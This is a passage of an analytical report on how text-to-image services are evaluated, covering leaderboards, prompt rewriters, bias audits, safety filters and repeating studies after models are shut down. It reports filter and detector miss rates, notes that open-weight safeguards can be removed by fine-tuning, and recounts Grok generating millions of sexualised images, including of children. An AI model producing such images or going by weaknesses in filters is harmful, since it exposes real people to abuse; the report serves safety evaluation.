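Some researchers have avoided these problems by testing only open models. *Semantic Approach to Quantifying the Consistency of Diffusion Model Image Generation* (Bent, 2024) examines how much a model's images vary when the prompt stays the same. Bent excluded DALL-E 3, Imagen 2 and Midjourney because their developers disclosed too little about how the models generated images and because, according to Bent, users couldn't set a seed. Another problem was that DALL-E 3's API rewrote prompts.

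Bent compared the consistency of images from Stable Diffusion XL and PixArt-α, using 100 prompts and 20 fixed seeds for each. On a CLIP-based scale where 100 means identical, Stable Diffusion XL averaged 88.9 and PixArt-α averaged 93.4. For 94% of the prompts, the score matched the majority judgment of 13 human annotators about which model was more consistent. The score with 20 seeds was within 1% of the score with 100.

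Excluding the closed models was sensible for a study that others could repeat exactly, but estimating variety doesn't require seeds. A tester can send the same prompt 20 times (Yossef and colleagues sent each prompt eight times) and describe the result as the variety of the service. Some closed services, including Midjourney, now accept seeds.

*Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Lee et al., 2023), usually called HEIM, is the best-known broad comparison from that period. It tested 26 models on 12 aspects, including image quality, bias and efficiency. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 was one of the few closed models, and Midjourney was absent. HEIM included Openjourney, an open model fine-tuned on Midjourney's images, but Openjourney's scores can't be used as a substitute for Midjourney's. The study also listed Stable Diffusion with an automatic prompt rewriter as a separate entry, so readers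 could see the rewriter's effect. HEIM's results are now mostly of historical interest, but few later rankings separate the rewriter's effect so clearly.

### Human votes and Midjourney

Today's most prominent rankings rely on people's preferences. A voter sees two images made from the same prompt by unnamed models and chooses one. A statistical model then converts the votes into ratings. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B is:

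P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

Artificial Analysis' *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology* describes one such ranking. The firm uses each model's published default settings, generates one image per prompt and sets the seed to 42. Screened evaluators vote, and the firm replaces some of the prompts every month, which makes it harder for developers to train for the test. Because the firm uses the defaults, voters also judge the effects of any automatic prompt rewriting by the service.

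In Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst had a rating of 1195 and GPT Image 2.5 Flare had 1189, each with a margin of error of about 9 points. A 6-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons, so the firm lists either model as possibly first. The open-weight FLUX.2 [dev] has a fixed rating of 1000, and the ratings imply that evaluators would still prefer its picture to Sunburst's about 25% of the time.

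The OpenAI entries are labeled "max" and cost about 21 cents an image. Their ratings may not apply to the low-quality setting that Yossef and colleagues used, even though both use the Sunburst model.

Developers often advertise a model's rank. Microsoft AI, for example, titled a announcement *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026), referring to another voting site. The announcement also reported a 79-point gain over the previous version, which is more informative than the rank because it implies that people would prefer the new model's picture over the previous version's about 61% of the time.

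The meaning of a rating can change when the voting rules change. When Artificial Analysis launched its ranking in 2024, it asked the public which image best reflected the prompt. It now asks evaluators which image they prefer. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena added comparisons made in the site's Agent Mode to its image ranking on October 26, 2026. Users can filter for those comparisons to check whether a model does better in that mode.

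Midjourney is hard to place in these rankings. When Artificial Analysis made its exception for Midjourney v6 in 2024, the model beat more than a dozen others, according to *Image Generators in the Arena*. The firm's current methodology covers only publicly available API endpoints, with no mention of an exception for Midjourney. Midjourney's absence from an API-based ranking is therefore not evidence about the quality of its pictures. A rating obtained through Youchuan's API might not apply to midjourney.com.

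### Scores that don't belong to the released weights

Open-weight models can also have scores that don't match the model people download. In 2024, Stable Diffusion 3 was near the top of the Artificial Analysis ranking when Stability AI was about to release the weights of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Artificial Analysis warned that the released model might be weaker than the one behind the API, which was presumably larger. Some scores in NVIDIA's paper on Nemotron-Labs-Image are likewise for a full framework, not for the released model alone.

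Even scores for the same open model can differ. Yan and colleagues list GenEval scores of 0.53 for Show-o and 0.54 for Emu3, while the BLIP3-o team listed 0.68 and 0.66. These gaps are too large to be noise, but different model versions or rewritten prompts could explain them. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the weights and look for the cause, but a reader who copies one number from each table could easily rank the models wrongly.

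### When the service is the right thing to measure

A good reply to many of these objections is that customers use the whole service. An illustrator choosing a subscription needs to know which service is more likely to return the requested picture, at what price and after how long a wait. A test at default settings shows this, even though it doesn't show whether the image model or the rewriter worked out the pizza puzzle.

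For this purpose, a refusal should score zero, because the customer receives no image. GPT Image 2's score on the general prompts would then be 0.951 instead of 0.97, slightly below Seedream 4.5's 0.957.

Average scores may still be a poor guide for customers who generate several pictures and keep the best. If each picture independently has a 60% chance of being right, four attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one that is right (1 − 0.4⁴). If a service's pictures are all very similar, they tend to fail together, and extra attempts help less. A service with a slightly lower average but more variety could be more useful to these customers.

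Whole-service scores are much less useful to someone who wants to know why one system beats another. A research team deciding whether to build a larger image model or add a better rewriter can't learn from GPT Image's score alone which would help. The experiment by Li and colleagues is more useful for that decision because it kept the image model the same and changed only the prompts. Qwen-Image's reasoning score rose by 23 points.

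## Testing safety when filters and model cannot be separated

A service may return few harmful pictures because its image model rarely makes them, or because its filters catch most of the ones it makes. The difference matters to a safety tester because filters can fail and developers often change them.

### DALL-E 3's safety layers

OpenAI's DALL-E 3 system card describes six safeguards. The last column of the table uses the letters from the formula for the whole service: I for the input filter, R for prompt rewriting, G for the generator and O for the output filter.

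| Safeguard | What it does | Part of the service |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data filtering | Removes the most explicit sexual and violent images, and some hate symbols, before training | G |
| ChatGPT refusals | ChatGPT declines to write a prompt for the image model | I |
| Prompt classifiers | Flag messages that may break OpenAI's rules | I |
| Blocklists | Catch listed words and names | I |
| Prompt rewriting | Removes public figures' names, describes people more specifically and makes branded objects generic | R |
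| Image classifiers | Check the finished picture and may block it | O |

The service could also replace a picture instead of blocking it. When a classifier detected a "racy" image (OpenAI's word for one with nudity or sexual content), the service resubmitted the prompt with a flag that steered the generator away from such content. The user presumably saw only the second picture.

OpenAI hired red teamers, people who try to make a system misbehave so that its developer can fix it, to test DALL-E 3 through both the API and ChatGPT. OpenAI says the two had different safeguards in some cases and could give different results, so a refusal rate measured in ChatGPT might not apply to a company that used the API. A single post on OpenAI's forum, *API Issue*, suggests this may still happen. In it, a developer complained that the API for GPT Image 2 refused prompts that ChatGPT accepted, even with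 moderation set to "low".

OpenAI could see which safeguard had acted when it tested 500 prompts from early users that were likely to produce pictures of public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, and the image-generation component refused another 29.0%. About 0.7% produced a picture of a public figure, and the rest produced other pictures. An outsider who received one of those other pictures might not know that the rewriter had changed "Lebron James" to "a professional basketball player", and might conclude that the model couldn't draw him.

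### The same result from different systems

OpenAI also tested DALL-E 3 on prompts that sounded harmless but tended to produce racy images. It reports that the rate of such images fell to 0.7% in the launch version, but does not give the earlier rate or the number of prompts.

Suppose the model produces harmful images for a share m of the prompts, and the filters miss a share f of those images. The tester sees harmful images at the rate:

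u = m × f

A u of 0.7% is consistent with many pairs of values, including these two.

| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful images the model makes (m) | 7% | 1.4% |
| Share of those the filters miss (f) | 10% | 50% |
| Harmful images the tester sees (u) | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| u if the filters stop working | 7% | 1.4% |
| u if a new filter misses only 5% | 0.35% | 0.07% |

Suppose two image generators, A and B, show users harmful images equally often, but A's filters block 90% of the harmful images its model makes and B's block 50%. A tester who counts only the harmful images that get through can't tell A from B, however many prompts the test includes. If the filters stopped working, A would show ten times as many harmful images as before, and B would show twice as many. If both had equally good filters, B would be safer because its model makes fewer harmful images.

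The tester can still set limits on m. Filters don't create harmful images, so m must be at least the share of prompts that return one. If the service also reveals its refusals, m can't exceed that share plus the share of prompts refused. For OpenAI's public-figure prompts, the range is 0.7% to 63.5%, which is too wide to be of much use.

If an API lets users adjust its filters, a tester can measure u, the rate at which it returns unsafe images, at two moderation settings. Dividing the looser setting's u by the stricter setting's u gives the ratio of their miss rates, because m, the rate at which the model generates unsafe images before filtering, is the same at both settings and cancels out. But m remains unknown unless one of the settings turns the filters off completely.

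Developers' documents can narrow the range further. In OpenAI's tests, the best version of its racy-image classifier missed 6.1% of racy images from early users and 21.9% of 64 difficult ones. If its miss rate on the adversarial prompts was between these two rates, m was between about 3% and 11%. This estimate is rough because other safeguards were also active. An earlier version of the classifier had missed 63 of the 64 difficult images, so replacing it could have lowered u considerably without any change to the image model.

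The formula also leaves out DALL-E 3's second attempts. If r is the chance that a second attempt is harmful and passes the filters, then u = m × (f + (1 − f) × r). For service A, an r of 2% would raise u from 0.7% to about 0.83%.

### When the developer measures both parts

OpenAI later published figures for both m and f. Its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a test in which OpenAI generated images from prompts designed to produce forbidden ones. An automated grader judged the images, and OpenAI checked which ones its prompt and image filters would have caught.

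| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Harmful, according to the grader (m) | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Share of those that both filters missed (f) | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Harmful images that would reach the user (u) | 0.87% | 0.84% |

With the filters working, instant mode and thinking mode were about equally safe, as an outsider would have found. But without filters, instant mode would have shown harmful images for 22.0% of these prompts and thinking mode for 6.7%. If only the image filter had failed, the rates would have been about 5.0% and 3.5%.

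OpenAI says it trained thinking mode to turn harmful requests into safe ones. Thinking mode's m is therefore lower partly because it changes the prompt before image generation begins, so the 6.7% doesn't describe the image generator alone.

The grader is a weak point in this test. OpenAI combined ten judgments per image but doesn't report checking them against human reviewers' judgments. If the grader and the filters miss the same kind of harmful image, the test counts those images as safe, and both m and f look lower than they are.

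For Images 2.5, OpenAI reported results by type of content. Sunburst showed harmful images for 0.52% of prompts about sexual content and 0.64% of prompts about violence. The service blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts but only 16.3% of the violent ones. Although the two published rates are similar, if most of those blocks stopped harmful images, a filter failure would raise the rate far more for sexual prompts than for violent ones.

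These rates also depend on the prompts. In the Images 2.5 test, Images 2.0, used as a baseline, showed harmful images for 1.64% of prompts, about twice the rate in its own system card. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, but a new set of prompts is the most likely reason. Comparing rates from different cards is therefore unreliable.

Safeguards also block acceptable requests. In March 2025, OpenAI tested 4o image generation on conversations from outside red teamers, with and without refusals by the chat model. Adding the refusals cut the unsafe rate from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised the rate of refusing acceptable requests from 5.9% to 14.4%. An outsider could have measured the combined result but not what the chat refusals contributed.

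### Demographic bias and the rewriter

Audits of demographic bias have a similar problem, because they cannot separate the model from the prompt rewriter. OpenAI found that DALL-E 3 tended by default to show people who appeared white, female and young, so it tuned ChatGPT's instructions so that rewritten prompts would describe people more diversely.

OpenAI compared six setups, some of which used a second language model to rewrite the prompt again. It scored each setup by its accuracy on tasks that represent the rewriting it wanted, and says the scores are meaningful only relative to each other.

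| Second rewriter | Original instructions | Tuned instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 64.0 |
| GPT-4 | 71.6 | 75.3 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 71.1 | 77.1 |

OpenAI launched DALL-E 3 with tuned instructions and no second rewriter because the other setups were slower and more complex. The launched setup scored 64.0. The scores measure only the prompts, so they don't show how much the images changed.

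Prompt rewriting sometimes went wrong. In a prompt about tiny potato kings, it added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles among the potato citizens.

OpenAI reported in 2025 that 86% of the individuals in DALL-E 3's test pictures were classified as male, which seems to conflict with its 2023 finding that the model favoured women. The prompts probably explain much of the difference, since the earlier finding came partly from early users' requests rather than a fixed set of test prompts. Changes to the prompt rewriting may also have contributed. The later test ran DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT and classified 90% of the individuals as white, so the rewriter evidently hadn't made these pictures very diverse. For 4o image generation, OpenAI reported that 67% were classified as white.

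The broadest recent independent audit, *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026), examined the attractiveness of generated faces. It tested 18 open-weight models and nine closed ones, including three versions of Midjourney. Each prompt named a sex, an occupation, and a race or nationality, but never mentioned looks. For all 27 generators, faces from prompts for white people scored higher on average than faces from prompts for Black or Nigerian people on two automated measures of attractiveness.

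The measures could be biased towards white faces, so the researchers also applied them to photographs of real people. On the main measure, the white–Black gap was 0.23 standard deviations in photographs and 0.61 in generated images. Bias in the measure therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap in generated images.

Alvero and colleagues ran the open-weight models with default settings and used the closed services as their developers offered them. The audit therefore measured the image model for open-weight systems and the whole service for closed ones. On the main measure, generated faces scored 1.49 standard deviations above photographs for open-weight models and 0.72 above for closed services. The closed models may be less biased towards attractive faces, or the services may rewrite prompts to describe more ordinary people.

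The apparent improvement in newer services may not be real either. Between Midjourney V6 and V8, the gap between generated faces and photographs fell from 0.88 to 0.36 standard deviations on the automated scale, but grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points in human ratings on a seven-point scale. The researchers rely on the human ratings for claims about what people find attractive.

Other audits that mix open and closed models need the same caution. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) compared gender and ethnicity bias in five generators, including DALL-E 3 and Midjourney V6.1. DALL-E 3's API rewrote every prompt, so its bias scores can't be attributed to its image model alone. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) found that between 82% and 99% of the scientists drawn by four generations of Stable Diffusion were male, although 48% of American scientists are women. A small comparison on five occupations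 suggested that GPT-image-1 was slightly less biased, but it couldn't show whether a prompt rewriter caused the difference.

### Auditing the rewriter directly

Some APIs return the rewritten prompt, which lets researchers study the rewriter separately. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) did this for DALL-E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5. The study used 280 everyday subjects, such as "a living room", first in English with no country named and then in 31 combinations of language and place.

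The rewriters often added stereotypes. They put snow, pines and birches into prompts about Finland, even when the subject was advertising or politics, and pyramids and sphinxes into prompts about Egypt. Prompts about the United States differed least from the version that named no country.

To find out whether these words affected the pictures, Urman and colleagues gave both the original prompts and GPT-Image's rewritten ones to two open-weight models that had no rewriter, keeping all other settings the same. The rewritten prompts produced more kangaroos for Australia and more cobblestones and pubs for Britain. The images also relied more heavily on a few recurring cultural details. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for this reliance rose from 0.75 to 0.86 for Stable Diffusion XL Lightning and from 0.85 to 0.98 for FLUX.2-dev.

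The experiment is strong evidence that a rewriter can cause stereotyped pictures, though it covered only four English-speaking countries. For India, the image models drew bindis and dhotis even from the original prompts, so some of the stereotypes came from the models. GPT-Image's own generator might respond to the rewritten prompts more or less strongly than the two open models did, and outsiders can't test that generator without the rewriter.

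This kind of audit also depends on the developer's cooperation. The researchers had planned to include xAI's service, but xAI stopped providing the rewritten prompts.

A rewriter can reduce bias too. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025) describes using different language models to rewrite prompts for the open-weight generators FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5. All the rewriters made the pictures more diverse, some much more than others. With Llama, one gender was still missing from the pictures for seven job prompts, but with Claude this didn't happen for any of them. Because the image models stayed the same, the difference must have come from the rewriters or from chance.

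### How safety benchmarks count refusals

*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and 13 open models on harmful requests. Twelve of the open models could generate images from text. Three language models judged the results.

| Model | Access | Harmful text-to-image results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | API-only | 26.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | API-only | 44.0% |
| Nexus-GEN, the lowest of the open models | Open-weight | 42.6% |
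| BLIP3-o | Open-weight | 61.6% |
| Qwen-Image, the highest of the open models | Open-weight | 73.1% |

The open models drew pictures whether or not the request was safe, so their scores are close to m. The scores for GPT-5 and Gemini are u, because their services also had filters. With a filter that missed a third of its harmful pictures, Qwen-Image would score about 24%, slightly lower than GPT-5. The benchmark therefore shows that the GPT-5 service was safer than unfiltered Qwen-Image, but not that GPT-5's image model was safer.

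In these tests, both closed services refused image requests only by returning an error or nothing at all, whereas the model sometimes answered text requests with a written refusal. This suggests that separate filters stopped the image requests, though they could have acted before or after the image was generated.

Lee and colleagues give a refusal a severity rating of 0 and a harmless picture a rating of 1. GPT-5 averaged 0.78 on the text-to-image prompts, so it must have refused at least 22% of them. They define the harmful rate as a share of "generated outputs", which may or may not include refusals. If a service refuses 40 of 100 prompts and returns 20 harmful pictures, its harmful rate is 20% if refusals count and 33% if they don't.

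Liang and colleagues excluded refusals from their capability scores, but excluding them from a safety test of the whole service would omit the cases in which the safeguards worked.

A model can also score well on safety because it draws badly. If it can't produce a recognisable weapon, the judge may rate its picture as harmless. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.53 between prompt-following ability and harmful images, but they calculated it from only four models, which is too few to establish a pattern.

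### Harmful documents and mistaken judges

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FVH-Bench*, studied pictures that are harmful because of what people can do with them, such as forged records or diagrams of dangerous procedures. They sent 669 prompts to 11 generators, apparently all API-only. The services refused 2.45% on average. GPT Image 2 refused the most, at 5.38%, but the pictures it returned scored 4.93 out of 5 for how fully they realised the requested harm.

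Because the filters blocked so little, u must have been close to m on these prompts. The results are better evidence about the models than results from a test in which the service refuses half the requests, although a rewriter could still have changed some prompts.

Zhu and colleagues excluded refusals from the picture scores and report that 94.62% of GPT Image 2's assessed pictures scored above 4 for harm. That figure and the 5.38% refusal rate add up to exactly 100%, which is puzzling because the two percentages should have different denominators. It may be a coincidence, or the researchers may have divided by all the prompts, in which case every picture the service returned scored above 4.

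Zhu and colleagues compared their automated judge's scores with human scores on 300 pictures and found an average difference of 0.20 to 0.35 points on the five-point scale, depending on the measure. GPT Image 2 led GPT Image 1.5 by only 0.02 points, a gap that a slight bias in the judge toward one model's style could easily produce.

*UniSAFE*, by Lee and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.962 between automated and human ratings. This is a strong result, but it doesn't show how often the automated ratings are wrong. A judge that rated every picture exactly half a point higher than people did would still correlate perfectly with them.

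False alarms matter most when harmful images are rare. Suppose 0.7% of a service's images are harmful, and a judge catches all of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. The measured rate of harmful images will be about 1.7%, and most of the flagged images will be harmless.

Zhu and colleagues also tested five publicly downloadable safety detectors on 500 pictures that people had confirmed as harmful. The detectors caught between 1.6% and 44% of them from the picture alone, so f in the formula was between 56% and 98.4% for this kind of harm. A company that relied on one of these detectors to make an open-weight model safe would have little protection against forged documents. The researchers' own method, which uses GPT-5.4 and is built around the purpose of each picture, caught 90.8%. It raised no false alarms on 200 harmless pictures, though that sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm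 rate of about 1%.

### From election prompts to pictures on X

In March 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested whether image services would produce election disinformation. It ran 40 prompts on each of four services: Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, Microsoft's Image Creator and Stability AI's DreamStudio. The services produced misleading images in 41% of all tests, and Midjourney did so in 65% of its tests. These figures are now out of date, and they were imprecise even then because each service received only 40 prompts. They also don't measure how many people were requesting such images.

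The early 2026 studies of Grok, xAI's chatbot, counted images that people had actually requested. Researchers could collect these images because Grok posted them publicly on X. According to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from more than 4.6 million such images and used AI to help classify them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 images in the sample, or 65%, were sexualised.

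The New York Times (2026) used a larger collection of 525,000 images. One AI model identified pictures of women, another judged whether they were sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports a third study that also examined 50,000 user requests.

| Study | What it counted | Share of images | Estimated total |
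|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | Sexualised images of adults or children | 65% | About 3 million in 11 days |
| The New York Times | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | At least 1.8 million in nine days |
| AI Forensics | People in minimal clothing | 53% | None given |

The three shares differ partly because the studies counted different things. Sampling error explains very little of the difference, since the margin of error for CCDH's 65% is only about 0.7 percentage points. Mistakes by the AI classifiers and disagreement about what counts as "sexualised" could matter much more.

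CCDH's estimate of about 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise because it is based on only 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Judging age from a generated picture adds uncertainty, but even the low end of that range would be a very large number of such images.

The day after CCDH's study period ended, X said it had limited image editing to paying users. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reports that people without subscriptions could still use the feature to undress people in photographs. X restricted it further on January 14, but according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the separate Grok app reportedly still produced such pictures. A tester who checked only X after that date could have concluded that xAI had fixed the problem.

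Observed use shows the scale of harm, which depends on how often people make harmful requests and how often those requests succeed. If one in 10,000 of OpenAI's 3 billion weekly images came from a prompt like those in the Images 2.5 test, and 1.09% of those images were harmful, people would receive about 3,300 harmful images a week. The one-in-10,000 rate is invented, and outsiders cannot replace it with a real figure because ChatGPT's images are mostly private.

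However, data on observed use can't replace prompt tests. CCDH's 65% is a share of the images Grok posted. It doesn't measure how often Grok fulfilled sexual requests, because refused requests left no image to count. It also doesn't show how Grok would respond to kinds of requests that few people made.

Researchers also need access to the platform. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh wrote for AlgorithmWatch that X had blocked the organisation's research into the problem.

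### Removable safeguards in open-weight models

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can measure m and f separately by running the model without any filter, counting the harmful pictures, and then checking how many of them a particular filter catches.

But anyone who downloads the model can leave out the filter, which raises the rate of harmful images from u to m. A developer can lower m by removing explicit pictures from the training data, but a user can fine-tune the model on such pictures. The modified model may then produce harmful images at a rate above m. A test of the released version therefore doesn't set an upper limit on later misuse.

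Suppose an open-weight model and a closed service both return harmful images for 0.7% of test prompts. The closed service's rate holds for similar prompts until the developer changes the system or the filters fail. The open-weight model's rate holds only for people who leave the safeguards in place, and people who want harmful images have the most reason to remove those safeguards.

A developer can also add a filter to a closed service for all its users at once, but not to copies of a model that people have already downloaded. This is a safety advantage of API-only models, but only if the developer uses it. X restricted Grok only after Grok had posted millions of sexualised images.

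## Repeating a test after the service changes or closes

A developer can change or close a service for all its users at once, which can leave researchers unable to repeat an earlier test. OpenAI has removed DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 from its API and set shutdown dates for every other API image model it released before September 2026.

### Three ways to repeat a study

Researchers can repeat a study of an image generator by scoring the saved images again, sending the same prompts to the same model, or testing the study's claim with new prompts, perhaps on another model.

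| | What it needs | What it can reveal | After the model closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-analysis | The original images and prompts | Mistakes in scoring or counting | Possible if someone saved the images |
| Rerun | The same model and settings | Whether the original images were typical | Impossible without the weights |
| New test | Any model the claim covers | Whether the claim holds beyond the original prompts | Possible only if the claim covers other models too |

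Betker and colleagues published samples and code from OpenAI's DALL-E 3 evaluations, so anyone with a copy can still re-analyse them. For example, people could count the objects in the pictures, which the automated judge couldn't do reliably. But the samples can't show how DALL-E 3 would have handled a prompt that OpenAI left out.

Researchers can sometimes repeat parts of a study after the model is no longer available. Nobody can repeat Urman and colleagues' audit of DALL-E 3's prompt rewriter, but anyone with their saved prompts can still rerun their experiment on two open-weight models.

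Testing a successor model is a poor substitute for rerunning the test on the original. If a researcher now finds that 60% of the people in GPT Image 2.6's pictures are male, compared with OpenAI's figure of 86% for DALL-E 3, OpenAI may have measured DALL-E 3 wrongly, or the two services may differ. The new figure is useful to people who use GPT Image 2.6, but it is almost no help in checking the old one.

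### How DALL-E 3 closed

OpenAI notified developers on November 14, 2025 that it would shut down DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. It removed both from the API on May 12, 2026, almost six months later.

Notebookcheck's *DALL-E leaves ChatGPT on August 30* (2026) reports that on July 31 OpenAI gave 30 days' notice that it would remove the "DALL-E GPT", a version of ChatGPT set up for making images. It's unclear whether this tool was still running DALL-E 3 at the end. Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images* (2026) says it stayed available while newer models replaced the technology behind it.

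OpenAI advised people to download their pictures first but didn't explain what would happen to the rest. Researchers who had left their test images in ChatGPT may therefore also have lost the chance to re-analyse them.

Microsoft also sold access to DALL-E 3 through its Azure cloud, but that access ended earlier. In *Confirmation on DALL·E 3 retirement timeline and extension policy (Azure OpenAI)* (Nico, 2026), a Microsoft moderator replied that the retirement date was February 18, 2026 and that existing deployments could qualify for a six-month extension. This conflicts with the general policy Microsoft had published by May, which doesn't let customers extend a retirement date.

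Customers seem to have lost access. HerrB92 (2026) complained in *Azure OpenAI/Foundry* on March 12 that DALL-E 3 no longer worked, and an unofficial tracker, *AI Foundry Model Availability*, lists it as retired. If Microsoft granted any six-month extensions, they would have run out in August.

OpenAI also says that "in some cases" developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity, which would give them continued access to a model after its shutdown date. It tells them to contact its sales team but doesn't say which models this covers or what it costs. There is no public sign that anyone has kept DALL-E 3 running this way.

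The last possibility is Bing Image Creator, Microsoft's free image website. DALL-E 3 was one of three models in its menu in November 2025, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Image 1, debuting in the top 10 on LMArena* (2025). By July 2026 the site used Microsoft's own model "by default", according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Image 2.5 Pro and MAI Voice 2 Flash*. It is unclear whether users could still choose DALL-E 3. Even if they could, a rerun on Bing wouldn't necessarily repeat a study done through OpenAI's API, because Bing had its own filters and, at times, its own build of the model.

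So there is no documented way for an ordinary researcher to rerun a DALL-E 3 study made through the API.

### Lifetimes are getting shorter

The GPT Image dates below come from OpenAI's shutdown lists and from OpenAI's *Changelog*.

| Model | API release | API shutdown | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | November 2022 | May 12, 2026 | About 42 months |
| DALL-E 3 | November 2023 | May 12, 2026 | About 30 months |
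| GPT Image 1 | April 23, 2025 | Scheduled for October 23, 2026 | 18 months |
| GPT Image 1 Mini | October 6, 2025 | Scheduled for December 1, 2026 | About 14 months |
| GPT Image 1.5 | December 16, 2025 | Scheduled for December 1, 2026 | 11.5 months |
| GPT Image 2 | April 21, 2026 | Scheduled for February 10, 2027 | Just under 10 months |
| GPT Image 2.5 (Sunburst and Flare) | September 8, 2026 | None announced by mid-November | Unknown |
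| GPT Image 2.6 (Sunburst and Flare) | November 4, 2026 | None announced by mid-November | Unknown |

GPT Image 1 had dropped off OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns by mid-November, which suggests that it closed on schedule.

Each model in the table with a shutdown date was available for less time than the one before it. OpenAI has also shortened the notice it gives before a shutdown. In the summer of 2026, it promised at least six months for generally available models and had no separate rule for image generators. By November, its policy allowed three months for image generators, and on November 10 it gave exactly three months' notice for GPT Image 2. OpenAI can shorten the period further because of safety or compliance concerns.

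Academic publishing can be too slow for readers to repeat a test before the model closes. CVPR, a major computer-vision conference, normally takes submissions in November and meets in June. A team that began testing GPT Image 2 on its release day and submitted in November 2026 would present its results about four months after the model closed. Posting the paper online at submission would give readers roughly three months to rerun the tests before the model closed.

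Moving a long-running study to the recommended replacement may help only briefly. In its *Deprecation Reminder* about DALL-E, OpenAI suggested GPT Image 1.5 or GPT Image 1 Mini, but both were due to close less than seven months after DALL-E did.

Azure sometimes keeps a model available longer than OpenAI does. Under the schedule Microsoft published in June 2026, GPT Image 1.5 closes on December 16, 2026, GPT Image 1 Mini on April 7, 2027 and GPT Image 2 on April 21, 2027. Researchers would have ten more weeks with GPT Image 2 on Azure. But Microsoft closed DALL-E 3 before OpenAI did, and it retired DALL-E 2 in January 2025, more than 15 months before OpenAI.

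Midjourney lets users select older versions, which is much better for researchers than shutting those versions down on a set date. But its terms allow it to change its algorithms, so a researcher who selects V7 today may not get the same V7 that someone tested last year.

Closures can affect studies of open-weight models too, if the researchers used a closed model as a tool. Li and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 rewrite prompts for Qwen-Image, and OpenAI plans to shut down o3 in the API on December 11, 2026. After that, other people can rerun Qwen-Image on any saved rewrites, but they can't use o3 to rewrite new prompts.

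### Changes under the same name

A shutdown is easy to notice because requests start to fail, but it's harder to tell when a developer has changed a service that still works.

Some model names are meant to point to different versions over time. OpenAI's "chatgpt-image-latest" referred to the image model in ChatGPT rather than to one fixed version. OpenAI's changelog dates several switches behind a similar name for its chat models, "chat-latest". For the image name, it lists a release, a fix and some new features, but no switch. Someone who used "chatgpt-image-latest" in May 2026, after ChatGPT had moved to Images 2.0, can't tell from the changelog which model made the pictures.

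Naming only the app and the month may also fail to identify the model tested. OpenAI introduced Images 2.5 in ChatGPT on September 8, 2026, so results reported from "ChatGPT, September 2026" could come from either Images 2.5 or the earlier model.

A snapshot, such as "gpt-image-2-2026-04-21", is supposed to stay fixed. It protects researchers against a new model appearing under an old name, but the rest of the service can still change. On August 20, OpenAI added transparent backgrounds to that April snapshot. This feature is optional and probably harmless to most studies. But a provider could also add a filter or revise a rewriting instruction without changing the snapshot name, and either change might affect every picture.

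On January 9, 2026, OpenAI fixed a problem that had made GPT Image 1.5 edit pictures in high-fidelity mode even when users asked for low fidelity, the default. The model had been out for 24 days. A researcher who tested how well it preserved faces in that time may have been testing the wrong setting, and someone who repeated the test in February might have concluded that the model had got worse.

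Microsoft began replacing Bing's DALL-E 3 build with a newer one, PR16, on December 18, 2024, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft nixes its Dall-E upgrade after image quality complaints*. Users complained that the pictures had got worse. On January 8, Microsoft's head of search said the company had reproduced some of the problems and would return to the older build, PR13 (Neowin, 2025). At that point, all "Pro" users and about a quarter of the requests using "boosts" were back on PR13, so two people who chose DALL-E 3 on Bing on the same day could get different models.

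Microsoft promises fixed weights for generally available models on Azure, but says that the weights of "preview" models may change. GPT Image 1 was still a preview model on Azure in June 2026, 14 months after OpenAI released it. Azure can also switch some customers automatically from a retiring model to its replacement. Researchers should turn this off where they can, because a script that keeps running on a different model mixes the two sets of results, which is much worse than a script that stops working.

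A model used to judge the images can also change. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images, and it advised customers to rerun their evaluations. If a researcher had used either model to score images, the scores could have shifted even though the image generator had not changed.

### Testing for a silent change

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a service changed between March and June. In March, the tester requests 20 images for each of 50 prompts, then repeats the requests in June with the same settings. A downloaded image encoder, such as CLIP, turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. The tester needs to use the same saved copy of the encoder for both months, since an encoder behind an API could change too.

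The tester then needs a measure of how similar two embeddings a and b are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / (2σ²))

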